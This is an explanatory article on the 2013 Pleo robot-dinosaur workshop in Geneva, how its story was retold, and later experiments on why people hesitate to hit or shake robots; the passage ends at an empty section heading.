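# The 2013 Pleo workshop and people's reluctance to harm robot dinosaurs

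## Robot pets and robot abuse before 2013

The Pleo workshop took place in February 2013 at Lift, a technology conference in Geneva. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Hannes Gassert, one of the conference's organisers, gave about 30 people robot dinosaurs to play with and then told them to hurt the toys. Everyone refused until, under a threat that every robot would be destroyed, one man took a hatchet to his group's. People who write about robot ethics still cite the workshop because the participants were reluctant to hurt the machines even though they agreed that the machines felt nothing. Darling has since retold the story on stage for Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot* and in a book extract, *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021).

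### How Pleo works

Pleo is a toy robot in the shape of a baby camarasaurus, a long-necked, plant-eating dinosaur. It stands about 19 centimetres high. Caleb Chung, co-creator of the Furby, designed it, and his company, Ugobe, began shipping it in December 2007. At $350, it cost more than a Furby and less than AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Ugobe called Pleo a "life form" and promised buyers that its personality would depend on how they treated it. The company went bankrupt in 2009, but the toy's manufacturer continued the product line.

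Pleo contains a lot of machinery for a toy. New Atlas' *Pleo* (2007) listed 14 motors, two main processors and four smaller ones, and Computerworld counted eight touch sensors under the skin, four switches in the feet and 14 force-feedback sensors. Pleo also has two microphones, and infrared sensors in its snout and mouth. Its bright blue eyes open and close, but the camera is in its nose. The repair site iFixit took one apart, and its *Pleo Teardown* lists a single accelerometer, which is the part that matters most here.

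An accelerometer at rest registers the pull of gravity, so the processors can use its reading to work out which way up the body is. The foot switches can detect whether the toy is standing on anything. When someone lifts a Pleo by the tail, the readings change and the software starts a routine of movements and sounds. The motors twist the body inside its rubber skin, and the head shakes. After a second or two the toy starts to whimper, and it gets louder for as long as it hangs there. This response requires only a sensor reading and a stored routine. The designers chose a whimper, but the same reading could have triggered a beep or a warning light.

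Darling bought a Pleo in 2008 and named it Yochai. While showing it to a friend, Sam, she explained the tilt sensor and urged Sam to hold the toy up by its tail. At first they were both fascinated. As the robot's cries grew more urgent, Darling writes, her curiosity turned into "gut-wrenching empathy", and she told Sam to put it down, laughing nervously to hide her panic. Then they both stroked it. Darling had previously petted the toy to find out how its program worked, but now she was trying to comfort it. She felt embarrassed because she knew exactly what the program did when someone dangled the robot in the air. Darling published this account more than a decade later, after making a career of the subject, so it may not describe her emotions exactly, but knowing how the robot worked clearly didn't stop her from reacting.

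### Anthropomorphism, social robots and moral status

Psychologists call what happened in that living room anthropomorphism, which *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines as the attribution of humanlike qualities to nonhuman entities. Pleo prompts a good deal of it. In *robot abuse*, the psychologist Charles Fernyhough (2008) described a video in which two BBC journalists played parents to a Pleo, first doting and then neglectful. In the doting version, they slipped into the high, sing-song voice that adults use with babies. Fernyhough knew the toy was "a lump of electronic circuitry" but still found the emotional impression powerful.

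A social robot is designed to interact with people through social cues such as gaze, sound and gesture. Examples include Pleo and Paro, a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use in therapy. People also anthropomorphise many machines that were not designed this way. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) retells a Washington Post story about a six-legged robot that the US military built to clear landmines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and dragged itself on with the rest, until the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it.

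Whether pity is the right response depends on moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. On most views, a cat has moral status, so someone who kicks a cat wrongs the cat. Most people think robots do not have it. When Yang and colleagues showed people a video of someone tearing the legs off a spider-like robot, one viewer saw no moral question, because the machine was "not alive and doesn't have feelings or emotions".

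Someone who believes a Pleo has no moral status can still think it wrong to torment one, because people may have indirect duties about how to treat it, which they owe to one another or to their own character rather than to the robot. A viewer in the same study, who had watched people knock a walking robot about, asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" The argument goes back to Kant, who applied it to animals. Darling gives the example of a parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet, which protects an expensive toy but also teaches the child not to kick the cat. Her 2012 article drew partly on this reasoning to suggest that the law might one day protect social robots.

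### A Barbie, a hamster and a Furby

Chung's earlier toy, the Furby, had already produced the same effect. In 1999 Freedom Baird, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that a Furby held upside down said "Me scared" until she righted it, and that she disliked hearing it. Baird proposed timing how long people could hold a doll, a live animal and a Furby each upside down before they themselves felt uncomfortable. The American radio programme Radiolab (2011) tried this in the studio with six children, aged about seven or eight according to Darling.

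The children held the Barbie upside down for about five minutes and stopped because their arms were tired. They held the hamster for eight seconds on average and the Furby for about a minute, and the presenter concluded that they had treated the Furby more like the hamster than the Barbie. "It's a toy, for crying out loud!" one child said, but another said that holding the Furby upside down had made her feel like a coward. When asked whether it was really scared, she answered yes, then no, then that she wasn't sure.

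This was a radio demonstration with six children, so it is weak evidence. The children were all in one room, could hear each other, and took the objects in the same order. They stopped holding the Barbie because their arms were tired, so its time doesn't show when they became uneasy and can't be compared with the other two. An upside-down Furby is also noisy, unlike a Barbie. The girl who turned it upright had just said "Can you be quiet?", apparently to the toy, and her first words afterwards were "That's better." She said only after the presenter asked that she hadn't wanted it to be scared. She may well have wanted both to quiet it and to keep it from being scared.

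Chung told the programme that a toy feels alive if it shows emotions, responds to its surroundings and changes over time. The presenter pointed out that the upside-down Furby does all three at once, since it reacts to its position, expresses fear, and protests more and more until it cries. A Pleo hanging by its tail does much the same and also squirms.

### The Pleo "torture" videos

Some people found Pleo's distress entertaining. On 7 December 2007, two days after the first Pleos shipped, a reader commenting under Slashdot's *Pleo Review* (2007) recommended a video of how the toy "responds to torture". At Maker Faire in 2008, hobbyists set a Pleo against a fighting robot with blades, which shredded it. Gizmodo's *Pleo Gets Thrashed at the Hands of a Battlebot* called the result "undeniably funny" and said the shrieks of small children in the background were perhaps the funniest part.

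Darling found the comments under such videos strikingly polarised. Some viewers were amused, and others accused the people who made the films of horrible cruelty. Commenters are not a representative sample, but upset reactions have continued. In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) used six automatic classifiers to analyse 103,413 YouTube comments on the mistreatment of other, mostly newer robots. All six agreed on about a quarter of the comments. In that group, negative reactions clearly predominated, and phrases like "stop bullying" were common among them.

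### Bartneck and Hu's experiments

At Eindhoven University of Technology, Bartneck and Hu asked people to harm robots (*Exploring the abuse of robots*, 2008). They wanted to test the "Media Equation", the claim that people treat computers and other media much as they treat human beings, and they reasoned that cruelty to robots would show where the claim stopped being true.

Their first experiment copied Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes. Milgram's learner was an actor who received no shocks. In Eindhoven the learner was a robot with a face that showed emotions and arms that shook harder as the voltage rose. The experimenter told each of 20 students and university employees that the robot had a new learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to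 teach it 20 word pairs and add 15 volts after every error, even if the robot refused to go on. The robot's lines, such as "Please, please stop," followed Milgram's script, though "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" departed from it. Participants who wanted to stop were urged up to three times to continue.

All 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% had done so, and the average last shock was 315 volts. The participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when urged. The comparison is loose, since Milgram tested different people in another country decades earlier. Because everyone reached the top of the scale, it is also unknown how much further they would have gone.

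Bartneck and Hu then ran a more extreme experiment with 25 industrial design students, aged 19 to 25. They gave each student a Crawling Microbug, a cheap kit robot that moves towards light. For 14 students, they set both of the robot's light sensors to high sensitivity, so that it followed a flashlight well. For the other 11, they turned one sensor down, so that it veered to one side. The cover story was that the researchers were breeding intelligent robots with genetic algorithms, programs that improve by passing on the "genes" of the better performers. Each student led the robot with a flashlight for three minutes while cameras and a laptop supposedly assessed it. The laptop then sounded an alarm and always gave the result that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass its genes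 to the next generation. If the student hesitated, the experimenter said that this was "absolutely necessary" for the study. Three refusals in a row would have ended the session.

Bartneck and Hu sorted the wreckage by the worst damage each robot had suffered.

| Worst damage | Followed light poorly (11 robots) | Followed light well (14 robots) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches, perhaps a broken antenna | 0 | 2 | 2 |
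| Cracked shell | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Broken bottom board | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one piece broken off | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Nearly complete destruction | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in level of damage, but the students hit the clumsy robots about three times as often as the capable ones. Bartneck and Hu speculate that the students held back because the capable robots seemed "sort of alive". They also caution that a cleverer robot looks more expensive, and people hesitate to smash expensive things. They add that the number of blows is a poor guide to what people felt, since a single hard blow might be a mercy killing and a series of light taps an attempt to limit the damage. Women had seemed to go about the job differently from men, so Bartneck and Hu added gender to the analysis, which left as few as five people in a cell. They call their results "more an indication than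 a solid proof", which seems right for an effect that only just reached statistical significance (p = .045).

On the few usable recordings, almost all the students giggled or laughed during the last phase, when they hammered the robot. Bartneck and Hu compare this to one of Milgram's participants, who attributed his stifled laughter to "a totally impossible situation". Several students expressed regret. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," another protested, "This is inhumane!" and a third called the robot innocent.

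Even so, the damage table lists all 25 robots, 17 of them with pieces broken off or worse. People could feel bad about hurting a robot and still do it, as long as an experimenter stood by, gave them a reason and kept insisting. It may have been easier because a Microbug can't whimper and the students had known theirs for only a few minutes.

Bartneck and Hu had planned to measure the students' reluctance by recording hesitation time, the interval between the instruction to strike and the first hammer blow, and by counting how many urgings each student needed. The video camera malfunctioned and recorded no sound for two thirds of the participants, which Bartneck and Hu call "embarrassing", so their data don't show how reluctant the students were.

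## The Geneva workshop and the differing accounts of it

People at the Geneva workshop spent most of an hour with a robot that could whimper, while Bartneck and Hu's students had three minutes with one that couldn't. The fullest account of that afternoon is in Darling's 2021 book, published eight years after the event. Her shorter versions leave out several steps and differ on some of the numbers.

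### From the fashion show to the hatchet

Gassert had been a year above Darling at school. In 2012 he asked her to give a workshop at the next Lift conference, and after a long phone conversation about empathy for robots, they decided to run it together. They bought five Pleos. About 30 people came, all aged roughly 25 to 40, and the organisers split them into five groups with one robot each.

The groups first played with the dinosaurs, petting them, trying to feed them plastic leaves and cooing when the toys responded to touch. Each group named its robot. Darling and Gassert then handed out pipe cleaners and construction paper and announced a fashion contest, for which the groups made hats and makeshift clothes. All five Pleos tied for first place. By then about 45 minutes had passed, and the organisers had not been sure anyone would want to play for that long.

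Before a coffee break, Darling and Gassert told the groups to tie up their Pleos so that the robots couldn't escape. Some people protested, but the groups leashed the robots to the table legs with rope. After the break, the organisers announced that the Pleos had been naughty and had tried to run away, so the groups would have to punish them. A few people gently told their robots off. Darling and Gassert said that a scolding wasn't enough and that the robots needed corporal punishment, which caused an uproar.

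The organisers kept insisting, and some participants tapped their Pleo softly on the back, hoping that would be enough, but nobody would hit one hard. Darling and Gassert assured them that they were free to damage the toys, which made no difference. Bartneck and Hu had worried that their students hesitated only because they were being asked to smash something expensive. The assurance makes that explanation less likely in Geneva, although the price of the toys may still have made participants reluctant to break them.

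One woman swept her group's Pleo into her arms so that nobody could strike it. Another participant crouched down and took out the robot's batteries. When the organisers asked why, the participant explained a little sheepishly that it was to spare the Pleo the pain. Removing the batteries also stops a Pleo from crying, which spares everyone within earshot. When Darling told the story on stage for Hidden Brain in 2017, the host, Shankar Vedantam, suggested taking the battery out of a Pleo just to stop the noise.

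The organisers then pulled a tablecloth off a bench, revealing a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. People winced, moaned and covered their eyes while giggling at themselves, and some crouched over their robots to protect them.

Darling and Gassert had expected the room to split, with some people refusing and others pointing out that the robot was just a machine. They had planned to raise the level of violence and see whether the split changed, as Darling also explained on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, *Mindscape*. They had reason to expect this. At a talk Darling gave at Harvard that November, one audience member admitted he had spent most of his teenage years blowing up Furbies in the woods, and Darling mentioned a woman who had told her she would have no problem torturing a robot. Ethan Zuckerman's blog notes on the talk, *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, include both remarks. But nobody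 at the Geneva workshop argued that the robot was just a machine, so the organisers started improvising.

Darling and Gassert first offered to let a group save its own Pleo if one of its members took a hammer to another group's. The participants groaned. After some discussion, a woman agreed to do it and put one of the other Pleos on the floor in front of her. Everyone stood around her in a circle while Darling and Gassert egged her on. She was smiling, and rocked back and forth as if to steel herself. Then she stepped forward, swung, and stopped halfway, laughing and covering her eyes. She bent down and petted the dinosaur. She stood up to try again but decided she couldn't.

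The organisers then threatened to destroy every robot in the room unless someone attacked a Pleo with the hatchet. Darling told Hidden Brain that this might have been Gassert's idea. After some hesitation, a man volunteered to sacrifice his own group's Pleo. He swung the hatchet at its neck while some of the others looked away, and it stopped moving after several blows.

The usual short version, that everyone refused, is true only up to the last threat. One man then destroyed a robot, and Darling doesn't mention anyone trying to stop him. He didn't necessarily care less than the woman with the hammer. She could only have saved one Pleo by destroying another, while he could save all the rest by destroying one, and he chose his own group's rather than somebody else's. His decision shows that the group's refusal had limits, which the organisers found within one afternoon by changing the terms.

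### The silence and the discussion

The room went quiet when the Pleo stopped moving. Darling writes that time seemed to stop, and that Gassert noticed the pause and suggested a moment of silence for the fallen robot as black humour. In her 2018 TED talk, *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*, Darling called the silence "half-joking, half-serious". Richard Fisher's 2013 account for BBC Future leaves out the joke. In the passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, the room falls silent for a few seconds, and the participants seem surprised by the strength of their own reaction. If an organiser turned the silence into a mock ceremony, only the first few seconds are good evidence of what people felt, which makes it harder to read the whole silence as grief.

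The tension then lifted, and the organisers led a lively discussion. Everyone agreed that the Pleo was an unfeeling machine. People said they personally felt uncomfortable mistreating it. But when Darling and Gassert asked whether the law should protect robots from "abuse", most participants thought the idea completely ridiculous.

Those answers are consistent, since people can dislike hitting a Pleo without believing that it suffers or wanting to ban hitting it. The last answer is awkward for Darling because she had already suggested legal protection for social robots in an article dated April 2012, ten months before the workshop, and the people who had just refused to hit a robot mostly rejected her proposal. She compares them to people in the early Western animal rights movement, who agreed that cruelty to animals felt wrong but balked at making laws against it.

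Darling and Gassert later looked through the photos they had taken during the hatchet blows. Darling thought the participants' faces contradicted their claims that the robot was just a machine. The photos are weak evidence of that, because someone can wince at a hatchet coming down on a whimpering toy and still be quite sure that it feels nothing. Darling describes a similar reaction of her own to Yochai.

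### Four groups or five?

The first published report of the workshop seems to be Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), the introduction to a podcast released on 8 March, a few weeks after the event. It gives little detail but reports that people who had bonded with the robots found the task "surprisingly difficult" and in the end killed only one Pleo.

In April, Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* published a short statement by Darling. She wrote that none of the four groups could kill their Pleo after an hour and a half of interaction, and that they wouldn't kill another group's to save their own. Under the threat to destroy all the Pleos, "Ralf was finally axed." Ralf was evidently one group's name for its dinosaur. Darling's later accounts give different figures.

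| Account | Groups or robots | Time before the order to hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable Research, April 2013 | 4 groups | 1.5 hours |
| Zuckerman, November 2013 | 6 robots | Not given |
| BBC Future, November 2013, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine | Not given | An hour |
| Hidden Brain, 2017 | 5 robots | About an hour |
| Darling's TED talk, 2018 | 5 teams, 5 robots | About an hour |
| Carroll's podcast | 5 teams, 5 robots | 45 minutes |
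| Darling's book, 2021 | 5 groups, 5 robots | About 45 minutes, then a coffee break |

Some of these differences may be compatible. If the groups played for 45 minutes and then had a break, about an hour would have passed before the order to punish the robots, and an hour and a half could be the length of the whole session. Zuckerman's sixth robot might be Yochai, which Darling had with her at the Harvard talk. These are guesses, and neither explains the four groups. The April statement has the advantage of having appeared only two months after the workshop. Darling gives five groups in all her retellings from 2017 onwards, but these don't confirm one another because they come from one person, who by then had told the story many times.

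The accounts also differ on who took part, which matters more than whether there were four groups or five. Zuckerman wrote that Darling had run the workshop "with legal scholars", which would make the participants' view of legal protection an expert opinion. But Darling told Carroll that Lift was an innovation conference that brought together "designers and technologists and all sorts of people", and her description is the better evidence. Zuckerman may have mixed up two audiences, since he was taking notes on a talk by a legal scholar and Darling had also co-taught a class on robot rights at Harvard Law School.

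It is also unclear how much the participants knew in advance. Darling's book describes them as unsuspecting, but according to Improbable Research, the workshop was titled "Harming and Protecting Robots: Robotic Dinosaur Abuse". The organisers' description, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted in *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014), is in the future tense, so they probably wrote it before the event. They said participants would explore "the psychology of hurting and killing robots designed to bond with humans". Anyone who had read that would have known roughly what to expect, though not about the threats. People who choose a session on robot abuse may also be fonder of robots than most, or more willing to play along.

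The conference programme might show what people read when they signed up, but no copy seems to be online. Improbable Research linked to a short video about the workshop and complained that it contained little about the outcome. Gassert ran the session with Darling and may have thought of its most effective threat, but there seems to be no account by him, at least in English. Almost everything known about the afternoon therefore depends on Darling's memory. The rope, the batteries and the closing discussion appear only in the book.

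Her versions agree on the main events. People who had played with the robots were very reluctant to hurt them, nobody could go through with smashing one Pleo to save another, and someone took the hatchet to a Pleo only when the organisers threatened the rest. She was already telling it this way two months after the workshop, so the story probably didn't grow much over the years.

### How the workshop became an "experiment"

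Few people outside robotics would have heard of the workshop before November 19, 2013, when Darling gave a lunchtime talk at Harvard's center for internet research, what was then the Berkman Center for Internet and Society. The center had announced a discussion of how people project lifelike qualities onto robots, without mentioning dinosaurs (*Science fiction or reality?*, 2013). Almost a hundred people came, and the talk had to move to another hall. In his notes, Zuckerman called the workshop an "experiment".

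Fisher's article for BBC Future, "Is it OK to torture or murder a robot?", appeared by the end of the month. On 29 November the roboticist Andra Keay (2013), in *Is it OK to torture or murder a robot?*, welcomed the major media's coverage of Darling's "research". The summary above her comment claimed that "people can't be cruel" to machines they have bonded with, but what happened to Ralf seems to contradict this. The first hostile reply came three days later, when Stuart Derbyshire (2013), in *No, you can’t kill a robot*, wrote for the online magazine Spiked that torturing a robot makes as much sense as torturing a toaster. A press profile published the same day, *Kate Darling, MIT Researcher Explores Peoples’ Connection With Robots* (2013), described her as "plotting her next experiment" and seeking funding for it.

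Smithsonian Magazine assembled its post largely from long quotations of Fisher and Zuckerman, and described the workshop as a "heart breaking experiment". All three sites' accounts went back to Darling, Smithsonian Magazine's by way of the other two, but a reader who saw all three might have taken them for independent reports of the same finding.

As the story spread, accounts of it tended to leave out the destroyed robot. In a later BBC News article, *Intelligent machines*, Darling described the participants' refusal and the threat that followed, but the article doesn't mention that the threat worked. *Who would kill a robot?*, a summary by the Swiss think tank GDI, says the participants "did not have the heart" to smash the dinosaurs and doesn't mention that one was destroyed. In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, a 2015 interview for Yes! Magazine, Nur Lalji instead wrote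 that "most people hesitated", which is much weaker than anything Darling has claimed. Darling herself describes the hatchet blow in her TED talk, but a few minutes later she leaves it out and refers to a group that "refuses to harm a robotic baby dinosaur".

The BBC News article also called the workshop "an experiment". Darling has said otherwise for years. Lalji reported in 2015 that Darling couldn't draw definitive conclusions from an uncontrolled setting. When Vedantam introduced the workshop as "a very interesting experiment" in 2017, Darling answered that it had taken place "in a nonscientific setting". She told the TED audience that it obviously wasn't a controlled study, and she writes in the book that it "wasn't science".

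The organisers used the word "experiment" before journalists did. Their description of the workshop promised that participants would "make social experiments" and record their reactions. That was a fair description in the everyday sense of trying something to see what happens. A scientific experiment would have needed a comparison, for instance between groups that named and dressed their Pleo and groups that didn't. In Geneva every group went through the same steps in the same room, in view of the others, and the organisers made up new rules when the old ones failed. At the Harvard talk, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project asked whether people would worry as much about someone torturing stuffed animals. Darling replied that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots. Darling's answer was reasonable, but it relied on Turkle's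 research because the workshop had no stuffed animals to compare with the Pleos.

Vedantam tried Darling's method on her in front of an audience of about 200. He had her name a Pleo Samantha, handed her a hammer and asked whether she would destroy the robot. "I only make other people do that," she said, adding that she already knew the results of her research and that smashing the robot would reveal something about her as a person. Vedantam admitted he had thought she was unlikely to do it in front of so many people, because it would make her look bad. The woman in Geneva had also been standing in a circle of onlookers when she put down the hammer. Later in the conversation, Darling said that she could smash the robot if she had to, and wouldn't have nightmares about it.

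Darling told him that Pleos were too expensive for a study with a hundred participants. When she and her MIT colleagues Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal studied the question in the laboratory, they used Hexbugs, simple toys that scuttle like insects.

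## Experiments on why people hesitate, 2013 to 2026

Cheap toys allowed researchers to test a hundred people separately, which the workshop couldn't do. The people in Geneva may have refused for many reasons. They may have felt empathy for the Pleos, or grown attached to them during 45 minutes of play. The names and costumes may have made the toys seem like characters. Everyone was also in a room full of people who were refusing, and few people want to be the only one to hit a Pleo. A Pleo is expensive, and some people dislike breaking anything that works. The organisers had also set up a sort of game about hurting and protecting robots, and participants may have thought they were supposed to refuse.

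Nobody seems to have repeated the workshop with the comparison groups it lacked. Researchers have tested several of these explanations separately, though usually with other robots and milder harm.

### Ten minutes of play, and five days of it

If play creates the reluctance, people who have never played with a Pleo should mind less when someone hurts one. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen had already tested this. Their paper, *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), appeared online three months before the workshop and in print in 2013. They showed 40 people videos of someone treating a Pleo kindly and of someone torturing one. Some participants had first spent ten minutes with a Pleo, and the others had never seen one. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people are stressed or excited,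 and asked participants how they felt.

The torture video produced more physiological arousal than the friendly one. Participants also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after the torture video, and expressed concern for the robot. Having played with a Pleo made no difference.

This counts against the idea that people have to bond with a robot before they mind seeing it hurt. The study could have missed a smaller effect of bonding, because it divided only 40 people into two groups and ten minutes is much shorter than the session in Geneva. As with the upside-down Furby, some of the arousal may have been a reaction to the noise. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the tortured Pleo made crying and choking noises, while the petted one purred and babbled.

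The same group then scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of someone treating a human, a robot and an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Brain activity was similar for the human and the robot in the affectionate videos, but differences in the violent ones suggested that people felt more concern for the human. The statement in the conference's press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), that there was "similar brain function when robots are treated the same as humans" therefore applies only to the affectionate videos.

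Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, sent 26 students at Bangor University home for five days with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot that plays games and shows emotions with its LED eyes. The students spent an average of 192 minutes with it, more than four times as long as the groups in Geneva had played with their Pleos. Before and after the five days, they lay in a scanner and watched videos of a Cozmo and a woman apparently receiving painful or pleasant electrical stimulation. The woman was acting, and the robot's "pain" was a stock animation.

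The scans relied on the fact that a brain region usually responds less to something it has just responded to. If people process a robot's pain as they process a human's, the response to one should be weaker straight after the other. Cross and colleagues preregistered a prediction that this weakening would increase after five days with the robot, but it didn't. The students didn't rate the robot's pain as more intense than before, and they felt no closer to the robot. Their median rating of their "overlap" with it was 3 out of 7 both times. Leaving out the six students who had played for less than two hours didn't change the main brain results.

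Neither experiment supports the bonding explanation, but neither asked anyone to harm a robot. Someone might calmly watch a stranger's Cozmo get a shock and still refuse to hit their own with a hammer.

### Striking a Hexbug called Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked people to hit a robot. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and assigned them at random to six conditions, with 16 to 18 people in each. Participants first watched the robot, a Hexbug Nano, which either scuttled about or stayed still. A third of them read nothing about it. Another third read that this was Frank, who was friendly and liked to play, and that his favourite colour was red. The rest read that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had been "behaving oddly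 ever since".

The experimenter then handed each participant a mallet and told them to strike "the object" or, in the second group, "Frank". A hidden magnet held the toy in place. Darling and colleagues used video recordings to measure how long participants hesitated, as Bartneck and Hu had planned.

People who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.44 seconds on average, against 3.53 seconds for those who had read nothing. Those who had read a history without a name hesitated for 6.06 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from the result for Frank. A name therefore doesn't seem necessary to make people hesitate longer, though a story may be. People waited 4.84 seconds before hitting a moving Hexbug and 5.13 before hitting a still one, which wasn't a significant difference. The stories increased hesitation mainly when the robot hadn't moved.

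| Average hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Hexbug | 5.05 s | 4.44 s |
| Motionless Hexbug | 6.45 s | 2.58 s |

Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about its personality. They admit they can't fully explain the pattern.

The evidence that the stories had an effect is weaker than the averages suggest. The two main comparisons only just reached significance (p < .045 and p < .047), and the tests were one-tailed, so they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled those values, putting them above the usual threshold of .05. The result for motionless robots is much stronger (p < .004) and survives a correction for multiple comparisons, but it comes from an analysis the researchers ran after the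 main tests. The stories may also have changed more than empathy, since saying that a toy has been around the lab for months could suggest that somebody there would miss it.

The best evidence for empathy comes from a questionnaire measuring empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others. Participants who scored in the upper half hesitated for 6.39 seconds and those in the lower half for 3.55 (p < .005). Among people who saw a motionless robot, empathic concern correlated moderately with hesitation if they had read a story (0.37), but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Darling and colleagues argue that worry about breaking something valuable wouldn't produce this pattern. One participant reported feeling sympathy for the robot "because I am also here in the Lab for a few month".

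This makes it likely that empathy had something to do with the delay, but a correlation can't show that empathy caused it. The researchers couldn't assign compassion at random as they could the stories, and compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the blow, and having just been slow to hit a toy might lead someone to describe themselves as more soft-hearted, though Darling and colleagues assumed that such a stable trait wouldn't be affected. The German researchers had found that people's reactions to the Pleo videos were linked to their tendency to identify with fictional characters. In the Hexbug experiment that tendency made no significant difference, perhaps because the robot was on the table rather than on a screen.

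The gap between the more and less compassionate participants was also less than three seconds. People in Geneva resisted repeated orders, so a short pause before hitting a Hexbug may be a different kind of reluctance. The researchers made the two harder to distinguish by scoring anyone who refused to strike as only one second slower than the slowest person who struck.

### What people think about while they hesitate

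Timing how long people hesitate doesn't explain why they do, so Riddoch and Cross (2021) asked people for their reasons in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*. They analysed interviews with 65 people in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, who had each spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. The participants drew Pepper, watched it do tai chi and play an imaginary saxophone, and answered its questions about a shopping list.

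Later, the experimenter gave each participant safety goggles and explained that this Pepper was "shatterproof", meaning it would break safely and be easy to repair. The task was to hit it hard once on the head with a metal mallet. The experimenter stopped participants as soon as they stood up to do it, and counted three protests as a refusal.

Only three people refused, and 44 got up without protest. But 37 said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper and had gone along because they thought the experiment required it. Participants gave many reasons for hesitating or not wanting to do it, and each could give more than one.

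| What participants mentioned | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| The robot's cost | 25 |
| Waste | 19 |
| The mallet, which was heavier than expected | 18 |
| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Fear that Pepper would react | 13 |
| Unfairness of hitting something weaker | 9 |
| Working out how to do the most damage | 7 |
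| Suspicion that it was a joke | 6 |

Hesitation time has a serious problem as a measure of empathy, because someone planning the most destructive blow and someone who feels sorry for the robot can both take ten seconds. Acting quickly is no better as a sign of indifference, since four people said it all happened so fast that they followed the instruction without thinking.

Some of the hesitation did look like empathy. About half the participants, 33, talked about Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Sixteen felt a connection, and nine of them mentioned the shopping list. For the list, Pepper had asked questions, such as whether they preferred tea or coffee, and given a scripted reply. One was surprised to have become attached "just because we had a wee convo". This gives the bonding explanation some support, but everyone had talked to Pepper,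 so it is hard to know how much the conversation mattered.

The ten people who spoke most clearly of a bond or friendship didn't score significantly higher on empathy than the other 55. This is somewhat at odds with the Hexbug result, but the group was small, and feeling attached to a robot isn't the same as hesitating to harm it.

Cost and waste seem to have mattered more here than in Darling's account of Geneva. People worried about the price even though the experimenter had said Pepper would be easy to repair, and three wondered whether they would have to pay.

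The interviews also suggest that people are usually more willing to hit a robot when they are cooperating with an experimenter. One participant said they would have refused if a friend had asked them to hit a robot at home. At the Pleo workshop, however, the organisers had just held a fashion show for the robots, so a cooperative person might reasonably have concluded that they were supposed to object.

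People's explanations of their own behaviour aren't entirely reliable, especially when the interviewer is the experimenter who gave them the mallet. One researcher did most of the categorising, and a second checked only about a tenth of the interviews. Still, so many participants mentioned cost or confusion that hesitation time can't be measuring empathy alone.

### Shaking a live Pleo

*Facing Social Robots* (Menne, 2020) reports the closest thing to a rerun of the workshop. Each of 119 people sat alone in a soundproof booth with a Pleo and Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from outside. Nao told the participant to teach Pleo to come when called. Pleo never learned, whatever the participant did, so Nao ordered a series of punishments. The participant had to shake Pleo by the tail once, then twice, and then do the same by the head. For some participants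 Pleo was switched on and cried when they shook it, and for others it was switched off.

Nobody protested, and all but one person obeyed. People reported more empathy for the Pleo that was switched on (21.0 against 18.8 on the questionnaire), possibly because of its cries, but they didn't hesitate significantly longer before punishing it. They also reported feeling happier after the session with it.

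Shaking a toy is much milder than hitting it with a hatchet, and these participants hadn't named their Pleo or made it a hat. They were also alone, which fits the idea that people in Geneva refused partly because everyone around them was refusing. But the two events differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference in behavior to the group. Giving the same order to people alone and in groups would be a better test.

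Menne also described the situation in writing to 129 other people. Only 20.2% said they would definitely shake Pleo once by the tail. That figure leaves out people who were less certain, but it is still far below the share who complied in the experiment, which suggests that people are poor at predicting how they will treat a robot when told to hurt it.

Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University, likewise asked people to shake a robot, which sometimes made pitiful noises and sometimes didn't. According to heise online's *Study*, Wieringa concluded that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it simulates pain. But guilt doesn't necessarily stop them. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites several studies in which robots' pleas generally left people unmoved. It also describes a 2007 video in which staff of the website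 DVICE laughed the whole time they mistreated a Pleo, and it interprets the laughter as a lack of empathy. That inference is risky, because the woman in Geneva who couldn't bring herself to swing the hammer was also laughing.

### Reactions to different kinds of robot

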